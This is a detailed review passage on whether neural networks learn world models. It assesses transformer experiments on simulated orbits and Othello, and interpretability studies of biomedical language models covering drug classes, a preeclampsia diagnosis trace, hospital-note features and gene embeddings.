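In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's laws. The experiment is modeled on the history of physics, in which Kepler's ellipses predicted where planets would be, and Newton's laws then explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that had nothing to do with planets.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that a transformer could read the positions as tokens. The transformer had 109 million parameters. After training on 20 billion tokens, it predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

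In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers created 100 small datasets whose answers were weighted sums of these quantities and fine-tuned the transformer on each. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states, so it did not generalise as the oracle did.

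They then tried a quantity that physicists care about, the gravitational force between a planet and its star:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The masses are $m_1$ and $m_2$, $r$ is the distance between the bodies, and $G$ is a constant. In one experiment, the transformer was fine-tuned on 1% of the true forces along the orbits of the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. A second experiment used about 10,000 simulated systems and only the strength of the force. Fine-tuning included two labelled observations from every test system, and the masses don't change within a system, so the transformer mainly had to learn how force varies with distance. The test also used the points whose states were closest to those in the fine-tuning data.

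To see what rule the transformer's predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. Three left out distance. The oracle's predictions gave the correct law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The formulas probably shouldn't be taken that literally, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are mostly error, the formula will reflect the errors in that sample. The result is still good evidence that the fine-tuned transformer had not learned an inverse-square law. A version trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses did not learn one either. Its predictions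 fitted $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, which falls with distance, but far too fast.

The researchers also ran a smaller test, reported in an appendix, on three large language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt. For each of five simulated solar systems, they gave the model a planet's position at 450 time steps and the force at 10 of them, and asked it to fill in the values for the other 440. They told the model that the planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the values it had to fill in were forces.

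Most of the predictions were poor. None of the formulas fitted to them contained the distance, which amounts to predicting the same force throughout an orbit. Newton's law almost certainly appeared many times in the training data of all three models, so they seem to have failed to apply it to unlabelled numbers. Five solar systems are too few to conclude much more, and newer models may do better.

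### Lattices, Othello and untrained networks

A transfer test needs a comparison with networks that were not pretrained, because fine-tuning alone can teach a network something about the state. Vafa and colleagues made this comparison for Othello and a lattice, which is a line of five positions along which an agent moves left, moves right or stays put. They tested a transformer and four networks that read a sequence step by step and carry a running summary forward (an RNN, an LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2). After pretraining, every network's top choice was always legal on the lattice and was legal more than 99% of the time in Othello. The table gives the scores without and then with pretraining.

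| Network | Lattice, respects state | Lattice, distinguishes state | Othello, respects state | Othello, distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | **0.71 → 0.70** | **0.84 → 0.62** |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
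| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the lattice, pretraining raised both scores for every network except the transformer. In Othello, pretraining made the transformer no better at respecting the state and clearly worse at distinguishing states. The other networks also got worse at distinguishing states, but they got better at respecting the state.

The Othello scores cover only the first ten moves of closely related games. In a random sample of games, two move histories almost never reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by recognising reordered moves. To rule this out, the researchers sensibly used 210 openings that all consist of the same ten moves in different orders.

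The same researchers also fine-tuned the networks on three more natural questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. Pretraining improved every network on every question, and it raised the transformer's accuracy on the disc question from 75.4% to 95.6%. The transformer had learned something useful about the board, although its inductive bias scores did not reflect this.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive bias scores do better on these questions. They combine the two scores into one ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB). Their numbers don't clearly support the claim. Among the pretrained networks, the RNN has the best ratio but the lowest accuracy on all three questions. They also give the correlations without their signs, so a negative relationship would look the same as a positive one.

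### Grouping states by what can come next

A network that doesn't generalise by the true state may generalise by something coarser, such as which next moves are legal. Two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves, and training a network to predict the next move does less to make it distinguish such boards. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Mamba model to output the whole board. When the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often still matched those of the true board.

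A more general test of the idea splits the score for distinguishing states in two. One part covers pairs of different states with the same legal next tokens, and the other covers pairs whose legal next tokens differ. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind of pair and 0.63 on the second. On the lattice, where the three middle positions all allow the same moves, it scored 0.63 and 0.71. All five networks scored lower on the first kind of pair in both tasks.

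So the networks tend to merge states that allow the same next tokens, but they still separate many of these states, because a score of 0.46 is well above 0. That fits the evidence from probes and edits that Othello networks represent individual discs.

A language model trained on biological text could do the same. In the simplified lac operon, "expression was" is followed by "low" in five of the table's eight rows. A model could predict that word correctly while treating the five rows as one state, but it would then have trouble with a new task that depended on whether the repressor was bound to the DNA.

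### Does fine-tuning erase what it is meant to measure?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so a failure afterwards might mean either that the network never represented the state or that fine-tuning damaged the representation. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning does the damage. They repeated the planetary experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force from the pretrained transformer, using 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

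| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the pretrained network's activations | **0.91** | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | **0.05** | 82% |

The comparison with raw positions suggests that the network had done much of the force calculation rather than just passing the positions along. Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. In the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with a planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. They call this erasure, though a drop of that size seems more like weakening.

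They blame narrow data. The star's mass was always the same in the fine-tuning set they reconstructed, so fine-tuning did little to preserve a general rule. This could explain the failure on our solar system, which has only one star. It explains the larger experiment less well, because Vafa and colleagues say they drew those 10,000 systems from the same range of star masses as the training data.

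The replication may also exaggerate the damage from fine-tuning. Internò and colleagues state that they fine-tuned the network exactly as in the original experiment, but they list a learning rate of 0.001, five times the rate Vafa and colleagues chose for predicting force vectors, and a higher rate changes a network more at each step. Their linear probe also learned from more varied orbits than the fine-tuned network did, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. The probe was also far from perfect. Its correlation with the true force fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the formula fitted to its predictions had an inverse-square term plus a remainder that Newton's law doesn't contain.

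The Othello results give some evidence against overwriting as a general explanation. If fine-tuning were destroying a good representation of the board, stopping early should give much better scores. Vafa and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning steps from 10 to 500. The transformer's score for respecting state fell from 0.78 to 0.71, while its score for distinguishing states rose from 0.59 to 0.63. The number of examples had a larger effect. With 10 examples the scores were 0.86 and 0.36, and with 500 they were 0.58 and 0.85, so each pair of scores applies only to a particular network and amount of data.

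Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulated supernova, Internò and colleagues found that pretrained networks predicted the next step badly and that linear probes could barely recover the gas's internal energy from them. Fine-tuning a whole network still gave predictions with a correlation of 0.71, presumably because it learned the task from scratch. Comparing the results with those of an untrained network would reveal this problem, but Vafa and colleagues report that comparison only for the lattice and Othello.

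### A correct model that is not Newton's

A network can also fail the test because it learned a different state from the one the researcher postulated, but one that works equally well. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on simulated orbits and varied how many past positions each received as input. They then used linear probes to look in the activations for the components of the force and the parameters of the planet's elliptical orbit.

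A transformer given only the last two positions represented the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) and the ellipse parameters less well (about 0.9). A transformer given the last 100 positions represented the ellipse parameters better (about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). It seems to have fitted a curve through the past positions and continued it, as Kepler might have done. It also predicted more accurately than the transformer that represented the force better.

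The state of a single planet orbiting a star of known mass can be described by its position and velocity, or by its ellipse and its place on that ellipse, because either description determines the whole future orbit. The simple version of the inductive bias probe treats the two descriptions alike, because it depends only on which inputs share a state. But the planetary version uses invented answers that are weighted sums of Newtonian quantities, so a network that stored ellipses would have to learn a complicated conversion from 100 examples, and might fail despite having an excellent model of orbits.

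Such a network would still have a narrower model than Newton's. If a second star passed by, the old ellipse would no longer predict the planet's path, but the force law would still apply. Among the three claims about biology, an ellipse can be enough for a state model, but a causal model needs something like the force.

Liu and colleagues also examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released and found a problem with its tokens. The tokens for neighbouring coordinate bins start training with unrelated embeddings, so the network has to learn from the data that the bins are close. After training, the best linear prediction of a coordinate from the embeddings had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map can't compute distances, and so can't compute forces.

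That can't be the whole explanation, because the same transformer predicted positions almost perfectly. It must have had precise positions available somewhere, perhaps in a form that a linear reading of the embeddings misses. But the general lesson about tokens seems right. In experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Their orbit experiments simplified the original in an important way, because every planet circled a star of the same mass and the force depended only on position.

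### From small networks to language models

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and each was trained on only one kind of data. Large language models are trained on derivations, explanations and reports of experiments as well as results, which might give them a different inductive bias. The planetary transformer's training data never included the word "force", so its failure is weak evidence about what a model could learn from physics textbooks. The appendix test on three language models is too small to settle the question.

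The results are more relevant to specialised models trained on biological measurements, whose training resembles the planetary transformer's. Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go", and his co-author Peter Chang says there is "a lot of hype" around such models, including biological ones.

Language models have a practical advantage for this kind of test because a researcher can put the invented examples in the prompt, as in the appendix test, without changing the weights. If the model fails, the cause can't be that fine-tuning overwrote what it had already learned.

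A model that fails this test may still have the right state but not use it by default. The evidence from Othello points that way. Editing the board state represented inside one transformer changes the moves it predicts, yet pretraining didn't make a similar transformer generalise by the board. The planetary prompt could be extended to check whether a language model lacks the law of gravitation or just doesn't apply it. If the model predicted the missing values well once the prompt identified them as gravitational forces, it would have had the law and failed to see that it applied. This would still be a failure for anyone who wants a model to notice a mechanism in unexplained data, but a much less serious one than not knowing the law.

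### What the test would need in biology

A biological version needs a postulated state and tasks that depend on that state but don't appear in the literature. The lac operon is suitable, and has six possible states if nobody can restore a deleted repressor gene. A researcher could assign an arbitrary code, "K" or "M", to each state, show a language model descriptions of some cultures with their codes, and ask for the codes of others. No paper contains these codes, so the model can't have memorized them. The descriptions should use the same words but differ in the order of events, for the same reason that the Othello openings all used the same moves.

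The six states form 15 pairs, and in 7 of them both states have the same expression. A model that grouped cultures by expression alone would fail to distinguish the states in those 7 pairs. Scoring those pairs separately from the other 8 would reveal the grouping, much as splitting the Othello score did.

When the codes are arbitrary, a sensible assumption about how people label things can lead to a poor score for distinguishing states. A biologist who saw "K" on two cultures with high expression and "M" on two with low expression would reasonably guess that the codes meant high and low, and would then give the same code to cultures in different states. Including every state among the examples would reduce the problem.

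A more natural task is to predict the smallest number of sugars one must add or remove to get high expression. For an ordinary culture, the answer is 0 with lactose alone, 1 with both sugars and 2 with only glucose. For a mutant with no repressor gene, it is 1 with glucose and 0 without, whether or not lactose is present. The state determines this number, as masses and distance determine force, and cultures with equally low expression can have different numbers. The researcher would give the model only descriptions and numbers, and the model would have to find the rule.

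As in the compression test, a low score could also mean that the researcher left something out of the state. The oracle can partly check for this if the answers come from real measurements rather than invented rules. An oracle given only the sugars and the repressor gene would wrongly predict the same expression for the two TMG cultures with different histories, so the researcher would know to revise the state before attributing the low score to the language model.

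## What is found inside models trained on biomedical text

Researchers can compare the activations of a network trained on Othello with the true board. They have no such record for the biology that a language model has read about, so they use labels, such as a drug's class, the diagnosis on a hospital note or the function a database lists for a gene. These labels describe biology, but they also appear in the training text, often next to the names they label. A model can therefore match the labels by learning biology or by learning how people write about it.

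So far, the evidence from inside these models mostly supports the weakest of the three claims, that they have relational knowledge. In one traced diagnosis, a model inferred a disease that its prompt didn't name, which comes closer to a state model. None of the studies tests for a causal model.

### Drug classes in two Llama models

Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, studied how models connect drugs with classes such as "vasoconstrictor agents", which narrow blood vessels. They took drug names and classes from US National Library of Medicine lists and wrote two-choice questions, picking the wrong answer at random. In one question, the options for a vasoconstrictor are ergotamine (a migraine drug) and Araldite (an epoxy resin).

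Guessing would get half the questions right. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, got 90% right, and OpenBioLLM-8B, a Llama model trained further on biomedical text, got 92%. BioGPT, an older model trained on biomedical literature, got 60%.

To find where the two Llama models handle drug classes, the researchers used activation patching. For each question, they wrote a second version with a different class, so that the other answer became correct. In the example, "vasoconstrictor" becomes "bronchoconstrictor" (something that narrows the airways), and the library's lists make Araldite the right answer. They ran the model on the second question, replaced some of its activations with those saved from the first, and measured how far the answer moved back:

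$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{second}}}{LD_{\text{first}} - LD_{\text{second}}}$$

Here $LD$ is the model's score for the first question's correct answer minus its score for the other answer, before it turns scores into probabilities. Suppose ergotamine scores 4 higher than Araldite on the first question and 4 lower on the second. A patch that makes ergotamine score 2.08 higher than Araldite has an effect of (2.08 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.76.

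Patching the class name worked in the first ten of the model's 32 layers. The strongest effects came from tokens in the middle of the name, whereas earlier research on general facts had found that the last token of the subject mattered most. The researchers also patched the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Patching one block had little effect, so they patched the blocks in about ten neighbouring layers at once. The largest effect within the class name then averaged 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

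Khwaja and colleagues conclude that early layers play a key role in storing knowledge of drug classes, but their result supports a narrower claim. The two questions differ only in the class name, so copying the activations for the whole name at the very start of the network would turn the second question back into the first. This would happen with any such pair of questions, on any subject. The effect fades after about ten layers, which is more informative because it suggests that the information has reached other tokens by then. But this doesn't show where the model stores the link between ergotamine and blood vessels.

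The middle tokens may matter for an equally simple reason. "Vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents" have the same ending, so their last tokens start out identical in both runs, and copying them at the start changes nothing.

Khwaja and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish drug classes with opposite effects, and wrote 300 prompts for each class. One pair was adrenergic alpha-agonists, which activate certain receptors, and alpha-antagonists, which block the same receptors. The other was stimulants and depressants of the central nervous system. Before the first layer, probes on single tokens were right 52% to 64% of the time, while probes on the sum of all the tokens in the class name were right every time. The researchers infer that the meaning of a drug class is spread across its tokens and is already present in the embeddings.

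Spelling is a simpler explanation. Before the first layer, a token's embedding in these models depends only on which token it is. The embeddings for "adrenergic alpha-agonists" therefore have the same sum in all 300 prompts, and those for "adrenergic alpha-antagonists" have a different fixed sum. The probe only has to tell these two sums apart, which requires no knowledge of pharmacology. It does badly on single tokens because the two names share most of their tokens. A control task with two meaningless phrases would have tested this explanation, but the researchers don't report one.

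Patching and probing both indicate that the information appears early and is spread over several tokens. This is weak evidence of pharmacological knowledge, because both methods compare two differently spelled names at the point where they appear in the prompt. The models' accuracy on the questions is better evidence. They can usually match a drug with its class, which suggests they have relational knowledge.

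### What a drug's name gives away

Even that accuracy may depend partly on drug names. Naming authorities give related drugs the same stem. Names of beta-blockers, which slow the heart, usually end in "-olol", as in propranolol and timolol. Names of ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure, end in "-pril". A model that had memorised these endings could put a drug in the right class without having learned anything else about it.

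One of Khwaja and colleagues' examples can be answered from the drug names alone. It asks whether viomycin or 4-fluoroamphetamine is a central nervous system stimulant. The second name contains "amphetamine", and the first ends in "-mycin", as many antibiotic names do. The researchers chose wrong answers at random, so few wrong answers would share a stem with the right one.

Drugs with misleading names would make a better test. Stanozolol ends in "-olol" but is an anabolic steroid, so a model that relied on endings would call it a beta-blocker. Another control is to use wrong answers with the same stem as the right one. Khwaja and colleagues report neither control, so their results don't rule out that the model relies on name endings.

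Genes pose the same problem. The names CDK1, CDK2 and CDK4 show that the genes belong to one family, and members of a family often have similar functions. A model could group these genes correctly by the first three letters of their names.

### Drugs that papers mention together

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, examined ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses in five open models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. They used four methods to estimate which layers handle each subject:

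- They projected the activations into fewer dimensions with an algorithm called UMAP and checked whether related items formed clusters.
- They measured how sensitive the model's loss was to the weights in each layer.
- They removed one layer at a time and had GPT-4o score how much the answer deteriorated.
- They patched activations between pairs of prompts.

In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, these methods pointed to the first six layers for age, layers 15 to 45 for drugs, and several separate ranges for symptoms and diseases. Most of the medical knowledge seemed to be in the first half of the network. In Qwen and GPT-OSS, most of the analyses pointed to the second half.

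Marinescu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth to check the maps against, but argue that agreement between four methods makes up for this. But the methods didn't use the same prompts. For age, the clustering prompts were sentences such as "He is 20 years old", while the prompt for removing layers was a question about how long people live around the world. Different layers might handle those tasks, so any agreement might be a coincidence. Some of the patching results are also unstable. The effect should usually lie between 0 and 1, but for drug doses it averaged 7.3 in Qwen, with an error of 12.3. This can happen when the two prompts produce nearly the same preference, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

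The clusters of drugs reveal more about what the models learned. For each drug, the researchers compared its average distance from other drugs in its group, $a$, with its average distance from the nearest other group, $b$:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means no separation. The table gives each model's score at its best layer, with the drugs grouped once by mechanism of action and once by medical specialty.

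| Model | Grouped by mechanism | Grouped by specialty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | **0.19** |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| MedGemma 27B | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Six other medical models | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.13 to 0.26 |

A score of 0.07 means that a typical drug is only about 7% closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. Choosing the best layer also inflates the scores. Llama's scores averaged over all its layers were −0.01 for mechanism and 0.05 for specialty. The margins of error are wide, but specialty scored higher than mechanism in ten of the eleven models and tied in the other.

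We would expect this pattern if the models learned mainly from co-mention, or which names appear in the same texts. Propranolol and the ACE inhibitor lisinopril work differently, but papers on high blood pressure discuss both. Timolol works the same way as propranolol, but doctors often prescribe it as eye drops for glaucoma, so it appears in a different literature. A model that relied on co-mention would put propranolol closer to lisinopril, and a model that represented mechanisms would put it closer to timolol. Shared stems in drug names could also produce some of the weak clustering by mechanism.

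The results for age also reflect how people write. A straight line through the projected activations predicted a person's age almost perfectly in every model, which is unsurprising because the prompt states the age. In one layer of Llama, however, the line broke between 17 and 18. This matches the age of legal adulthood in many countries, since human biology does not change abruptly at 18.

For four diseases, including Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, the researchers also wrote prompts that described each stage. In the maps of many Llama layers, late stages were closer to the healthy stage than some middle stages were. A state model of a progressive disease shouldn't confuse late stages with the healthy one, but the maps are only weak evidence that Llama does this, because UMAP preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves longer distances. Overall, the maps offer limited support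 for relational knowledge and little evidence about the stronger claims.

### A diagnosis that the prompt never names

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, answered a question about a patient. The patient was 32 years old and 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy, although the prompt didn't mention preeclampsia.

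*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes two ways a model could reach the answer "visual disturbances". It could go there directly from the words in the prompt, which wouldn't require any grasp of the disease. Or it could go from the symptoms to preeclampsia, and from preeclampsia to its other symptoms.

To find out which, the Anthropic researchers described the model's calculations in terms of features, each of which responds to a recognisable topic. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each feature contributed to other features and to the answer. Features for preeclampsia were active, and their strongest inputs were the features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure. The preeclampsia features activated features for visual problems and protein in the urine. Features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts,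 were also active.

The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for its symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. This resembles the Othello edits, in which changing the represented board changed the predicted moves. The result is strong evidence that the model's answer in this case depended on a representation of the disease. Shared names can't explain the result, because the prompt doesn't contain the name of the disease.

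Co-mention remains a possible explanation. Texts about pregnancy and high blood pressure often mention preeclampsia, and texts about preeclampsia often mention visual disturbances, so two learned associations in a row would produce the same graph. The model inferred something about the patient's condition and used it, as a state model must, but a state model must also respond correctly when the details change. Preeclampsia rarely develops before the 20th week of pregnancy. If the patient were 10 weeks pregnant, the representation of preeclampsia should be much weaker in a model that tracked her state, but not in one that linked preeclampsia with any pregnancy.

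The trace also provides no evidence for a causal model of preeclampsia. The model inferred a disease from signs, then another sign from the disease, which doesn't require knowledge of what would happen if a doctor lowered the patient's blood pressure. Suppressing a feature doesn't test for that knowledge either, because it intervenes on the network rather than the patient.

The Anthropic researchers call the trace a single, brief case study with textbook symptoms. Some of their other traces were less clear-cut. In a case of sudden severe headache, features for meningitis were active, although meningitis wasn't a particularly likely diagnosis. In a case with signs of heart failure, the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had weighed the possible diagnoses against each other.

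### Diagnoses in thousands of hospital notes

A more recent paper, *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026), covers far more cases but examines a coarser question. It studied eleven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, using 8,617 hospital discharge summaries. Trained coders had assigned diagnosis codes to each summary, and the researchers grouped the main codes into 17 chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease.

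The researchers analysed the activations with sparse autoencoders, second networks that re-express activations as a few active features from a large set. For each chapter, they looked for the single feature that best separated its notes from the others. They measured this separation by AUC, the chance that a random note from the chapter scores higher than a random note from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. On patients whose notes they hadn't used to choose the features, the AUC at the best layer was 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models.

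Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the features respond to the patient's situation rather than to vocabulary. They took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many became active on other texts. In the Qwen models, a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten, and notes from the neighbouring chapter activated 0.3 to 0.6.

This makes it unlikely that the features detect only the names of diseases. However, discharge summaries also mention drugs, tests and procedures, and the words for these differ between a note about heart disease and one about pneumonia. The features also separated the chapters almost as well in the earliest layers as in later ones, as we would expect if the words alone were enough to tell the chapters apart. Applying Li and colleagues' standard for a learned world model therefore requires comparing the features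 with a classifier that only counts the words in each note.

The researchers also tested whether the models use these representations. They built a direction $v_C$ for each chapter $C$ from the features that distinguished its notes, and added it to the activations while the model chose among the 17 chapters:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,v_C$$

They chose the layer and the strength $\alpha$ on half the notes and measured the effect on the other half. In the Qwen models, adding the correct chapter's direction raised the probability of the correct answer by 4.1 to 7.8 percentage points. In the Gemma models the increase was 0.1 to 1.9 points, and in two of the six it was too small to distinguish from zero.

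These experiments had the best controls of the internal studies. The researchers tried random directions, directions for the wrong chapter, directions built from shuffled labels, and directions that directly favour the letter of the correct answer. They report that none of these explained the effect. But in some models, the advantage over random directions is larger than the actual improvement. In the pretrained version of Gemma 3 27B, the correct direction raised the probability by only 0.15 points but beat random directions by 3.3 points, so nearly all of its advantage came from random directions lowering the probability.

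The tests also show that a representation can be easy to read at a depth where editing it has little effect. In one Qwen model, changing the strength of the direction moved the answer's probability by up to 0.283 at the most effective depth, but by only 0.022 at other depths where the chapter was about as easy to read.

When three of the models wrote free-text diagnoses, steering them towards the correct chapter gave 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. These effects are much weaker than those of the Othello edits. They are evidence of relational knowledge, because the models connect a note's contents with a broad type of illness and make some use of that connection. The experiments don't test for a state model, since discharge summaries normally include the diagnosis and the 17 chapters contain almost no information about how a patient's condition will change.

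### When the labels are already in the text

Earlier studies concentrated on embeddings. Wysocki (2024), in *Transformers and the representation of biomedical background knowledge*, probed BioBERT and BioMegatron, two models trained on biomedical text, and clustered their embeddings of genes, gene variants, drugs and diseases. The models encoded biological knowledge relevant to interpreting mutations in cancer, but lost some of it when researchers fine-tuned them for specific tasks. This lends some support to the argument that fine-tuning a model to test its knowledge can damage that knowledge, as Internò and colleagues claimed for planetary orbits. As with the Llama models, the evidence is for relational knowledge.

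GenePT, which Yiqun Chen and James Zou introduced in 2023, uses text more directly. It takes a short summary of each gene, mostly from the public database NCBI Gene, and uses one of OpenAI's text-embedding models to turn it into a list of numbers that represents the gene. To represent a cell, GenePT averages the lists for the cell's genes, giving more weight to genes that the cell expresses strongly.

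This simple method did surprisingly well against models trained on measurements from millions of cells. *Language-guided biology* (Zou, 2025) reports that GenePT reached an AUC of 0.82 on a test of whether two genes share a function, compared with 0.66 for Geneformer and 0.77 for the previous best method.

GenePT's predictions also had the highest correlation with measured results on all six datasets that recorded how perturbing some genes changed the activity of others. Its correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, though on three of the datasets it led scGPT, another cell model, by 0.03 or less. To make these predictions, Zou trained a separate model on the measured effects of some genes. The text embeddings helped that model apply what it had learned to other genes, which may only require knowing which genes are similar.

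Zou notes that the summaries didn't contain the gene interactions used in the first test, but summaries can show that two genes are related without mentioning them as a pair. His example description, of the gene CD24, lists functions such as "protein kinase binding" from the Gene Ontology, a database that describes genes in a fixed vocabulary. If a test labels two genes as related because the Gene Ontology gives both that function, and both descriptions contain the phrase, an embedding model can identify the relationship from the similarity of the texts alone.

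*When gene summaries reveal the answers* (2026) examines this circularity with 19,256 human genes. One version of its text leaves out summaries that software generated from database records. Another also masks each gene's current and former names to address the problem of shared stems. A fall in accuracy after the first change would suggest that the generated summaries had supplied answers, and a further fall after the second that the names had helped.

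GenePT's success also doesn't show how much biology the embedding model has learned, because people had already written the relevant facts into the summaries. *GenePT Revisited* tests different embedding models on four kinds of gene and cell task while keeping the rest of the method fixed. This helps separate the model's contribution from that of the summaries, but a model might still do better only because it is better at recognising similar texts.

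GenePT is therefore evidence of relational knowledge. It can't model changes in a gene's activity, because it gives each gene one fixed list of numbers. In a version for bacteria, the lac repressor gene would have the same list whether or not the cell had lactose.

### Well-known and obscure genes

If models learn about genes from papers, they should know more about the genes that researchers write about most. In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this using models' answers rather than their activations. They generated more than 540,000 questions from public databases, covering over 190,000 human genes, many of them predicted or non-coding. They then tested 27 models on a sample of 2,710 questions. The newest were 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

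Genes whose names begin with "LOC" served as examples of obscure genes. These are predicted genes that have no standard name yet, and few papers mention them. The models were substantially more accurate on genes with standard names in all three tasks that compared the two groups.

The comparison doesn't show that the number of papers caused the difference. As Huang and colleagues point out, the names of well-known genes often contain clues to the answer, while a LOC name is mostly an arbitrary number. Comparing much-studied and little-studied genes that all have standard names would remove most of this problem.

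The scores on different kinds of question also suggest that names matter. All 27 models did better on questions about a gene's synonyms than on questions about which chromosome it is on. GPT-5, for example, scored 83.9 on synonyms and 53.5 on chromosomes. Names can often help with synonym questions but rarely with chromosome questions, which may also be harder for other reasons.

Further training on biomedical text didn't reliably help. BioMistral-7B, trained on biomedical papers, scored 33.6 overall, compared with 34.0 for Mistral-7B. Without the Gene Ontology questions, MedGemma 27B averaged 44.9 and Gemma 3 27B averaged 47.8. The gap between their reported averages, 41.3 and 47.8, is larger because only MedGemma's includes those questions, which were hard for every model. Huang and colleagues suggest that papers and clinical notes don't contain many of the detailed gene facts needed to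 answer the questions.

The questions also came from databases that may have been in the models' training data. In one task, models had to summarise what a gene does, and part of the score depended on how much of the wording matched the summary in NCBI Gene. For the gene SHOC2, giving Claude 4.5 Sonnet the relevant abstracts reduced this overlap from 0.37 to 0.20. Other models given the abstracts added details about how the gene's protein works, which made their answers less similar to the NCBI text. A high score without the abstracts may therefore partly reflect memorisation of the NCBI summary.

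The benchmark provides evidence that models have learned relational knowledge, which varies from gene to gene. It treats each gene separately, so it can't show whether a model has learned how a change in one gene affects another.

### Which explanations remain

The table shows whether each study ruled out the three simpler explanations for its main result.

| Study | Shared names | Co-mention | Labels the model has read |
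|---|---|---|---|
| Khwaja and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Marinescu and colleagues | no | no, and the drug clusters fit it | no |
| Anthropic's diagnosis trace | **yes** | no | no, the case was a textbook one |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | partly | no | **probably**, because access to the notes is restricted |
| GenePT | no | no | no |
| Huang and colleagues | no | no | no |

Co-mention is the hardest explanation to rule out because real biological relationships also cause names to appear together. Deleting every text that mentions two related drugs would remove much of the evidence from which a model could learn the relationship. A more practical control is to compare pairs that appear together equally often but are related in different ways. Researchers can count how often each pair appears together if the model's training data is public.

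Phentolamine and tamsulosin would make a good test pair. Both block alpha-adrenergic receptors, but doctors use phentolamine mainly for dangerous rises in blood pressure and tamsulosin for an enlarged prostate, and their names have different endings. If a model placed them closer together than drug pairs that are mentioned together just as often but have different mechanisms, neither names nor co-mention would easily explain the result. It would support relational knowledge of mechanisms, but not a causal model of what the drugs do, because the training text might have stated that both are alpha-blockers.

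## Predicting the results of biological experiments

A drug's class or a gene's function usually appears in a model's training text, so a model that gives it correctly may only be repeating that text. The result of an experiment still in progress is not yet in any text, so a model has to predict it from what it learned about other experiments. This makes a good forecast better evidence of a world model than a good answer to a textbook question. Many experiments also involve an intervention, such as deleting a gene, so forecasts can test the causal claim as well as the two weaker ones.

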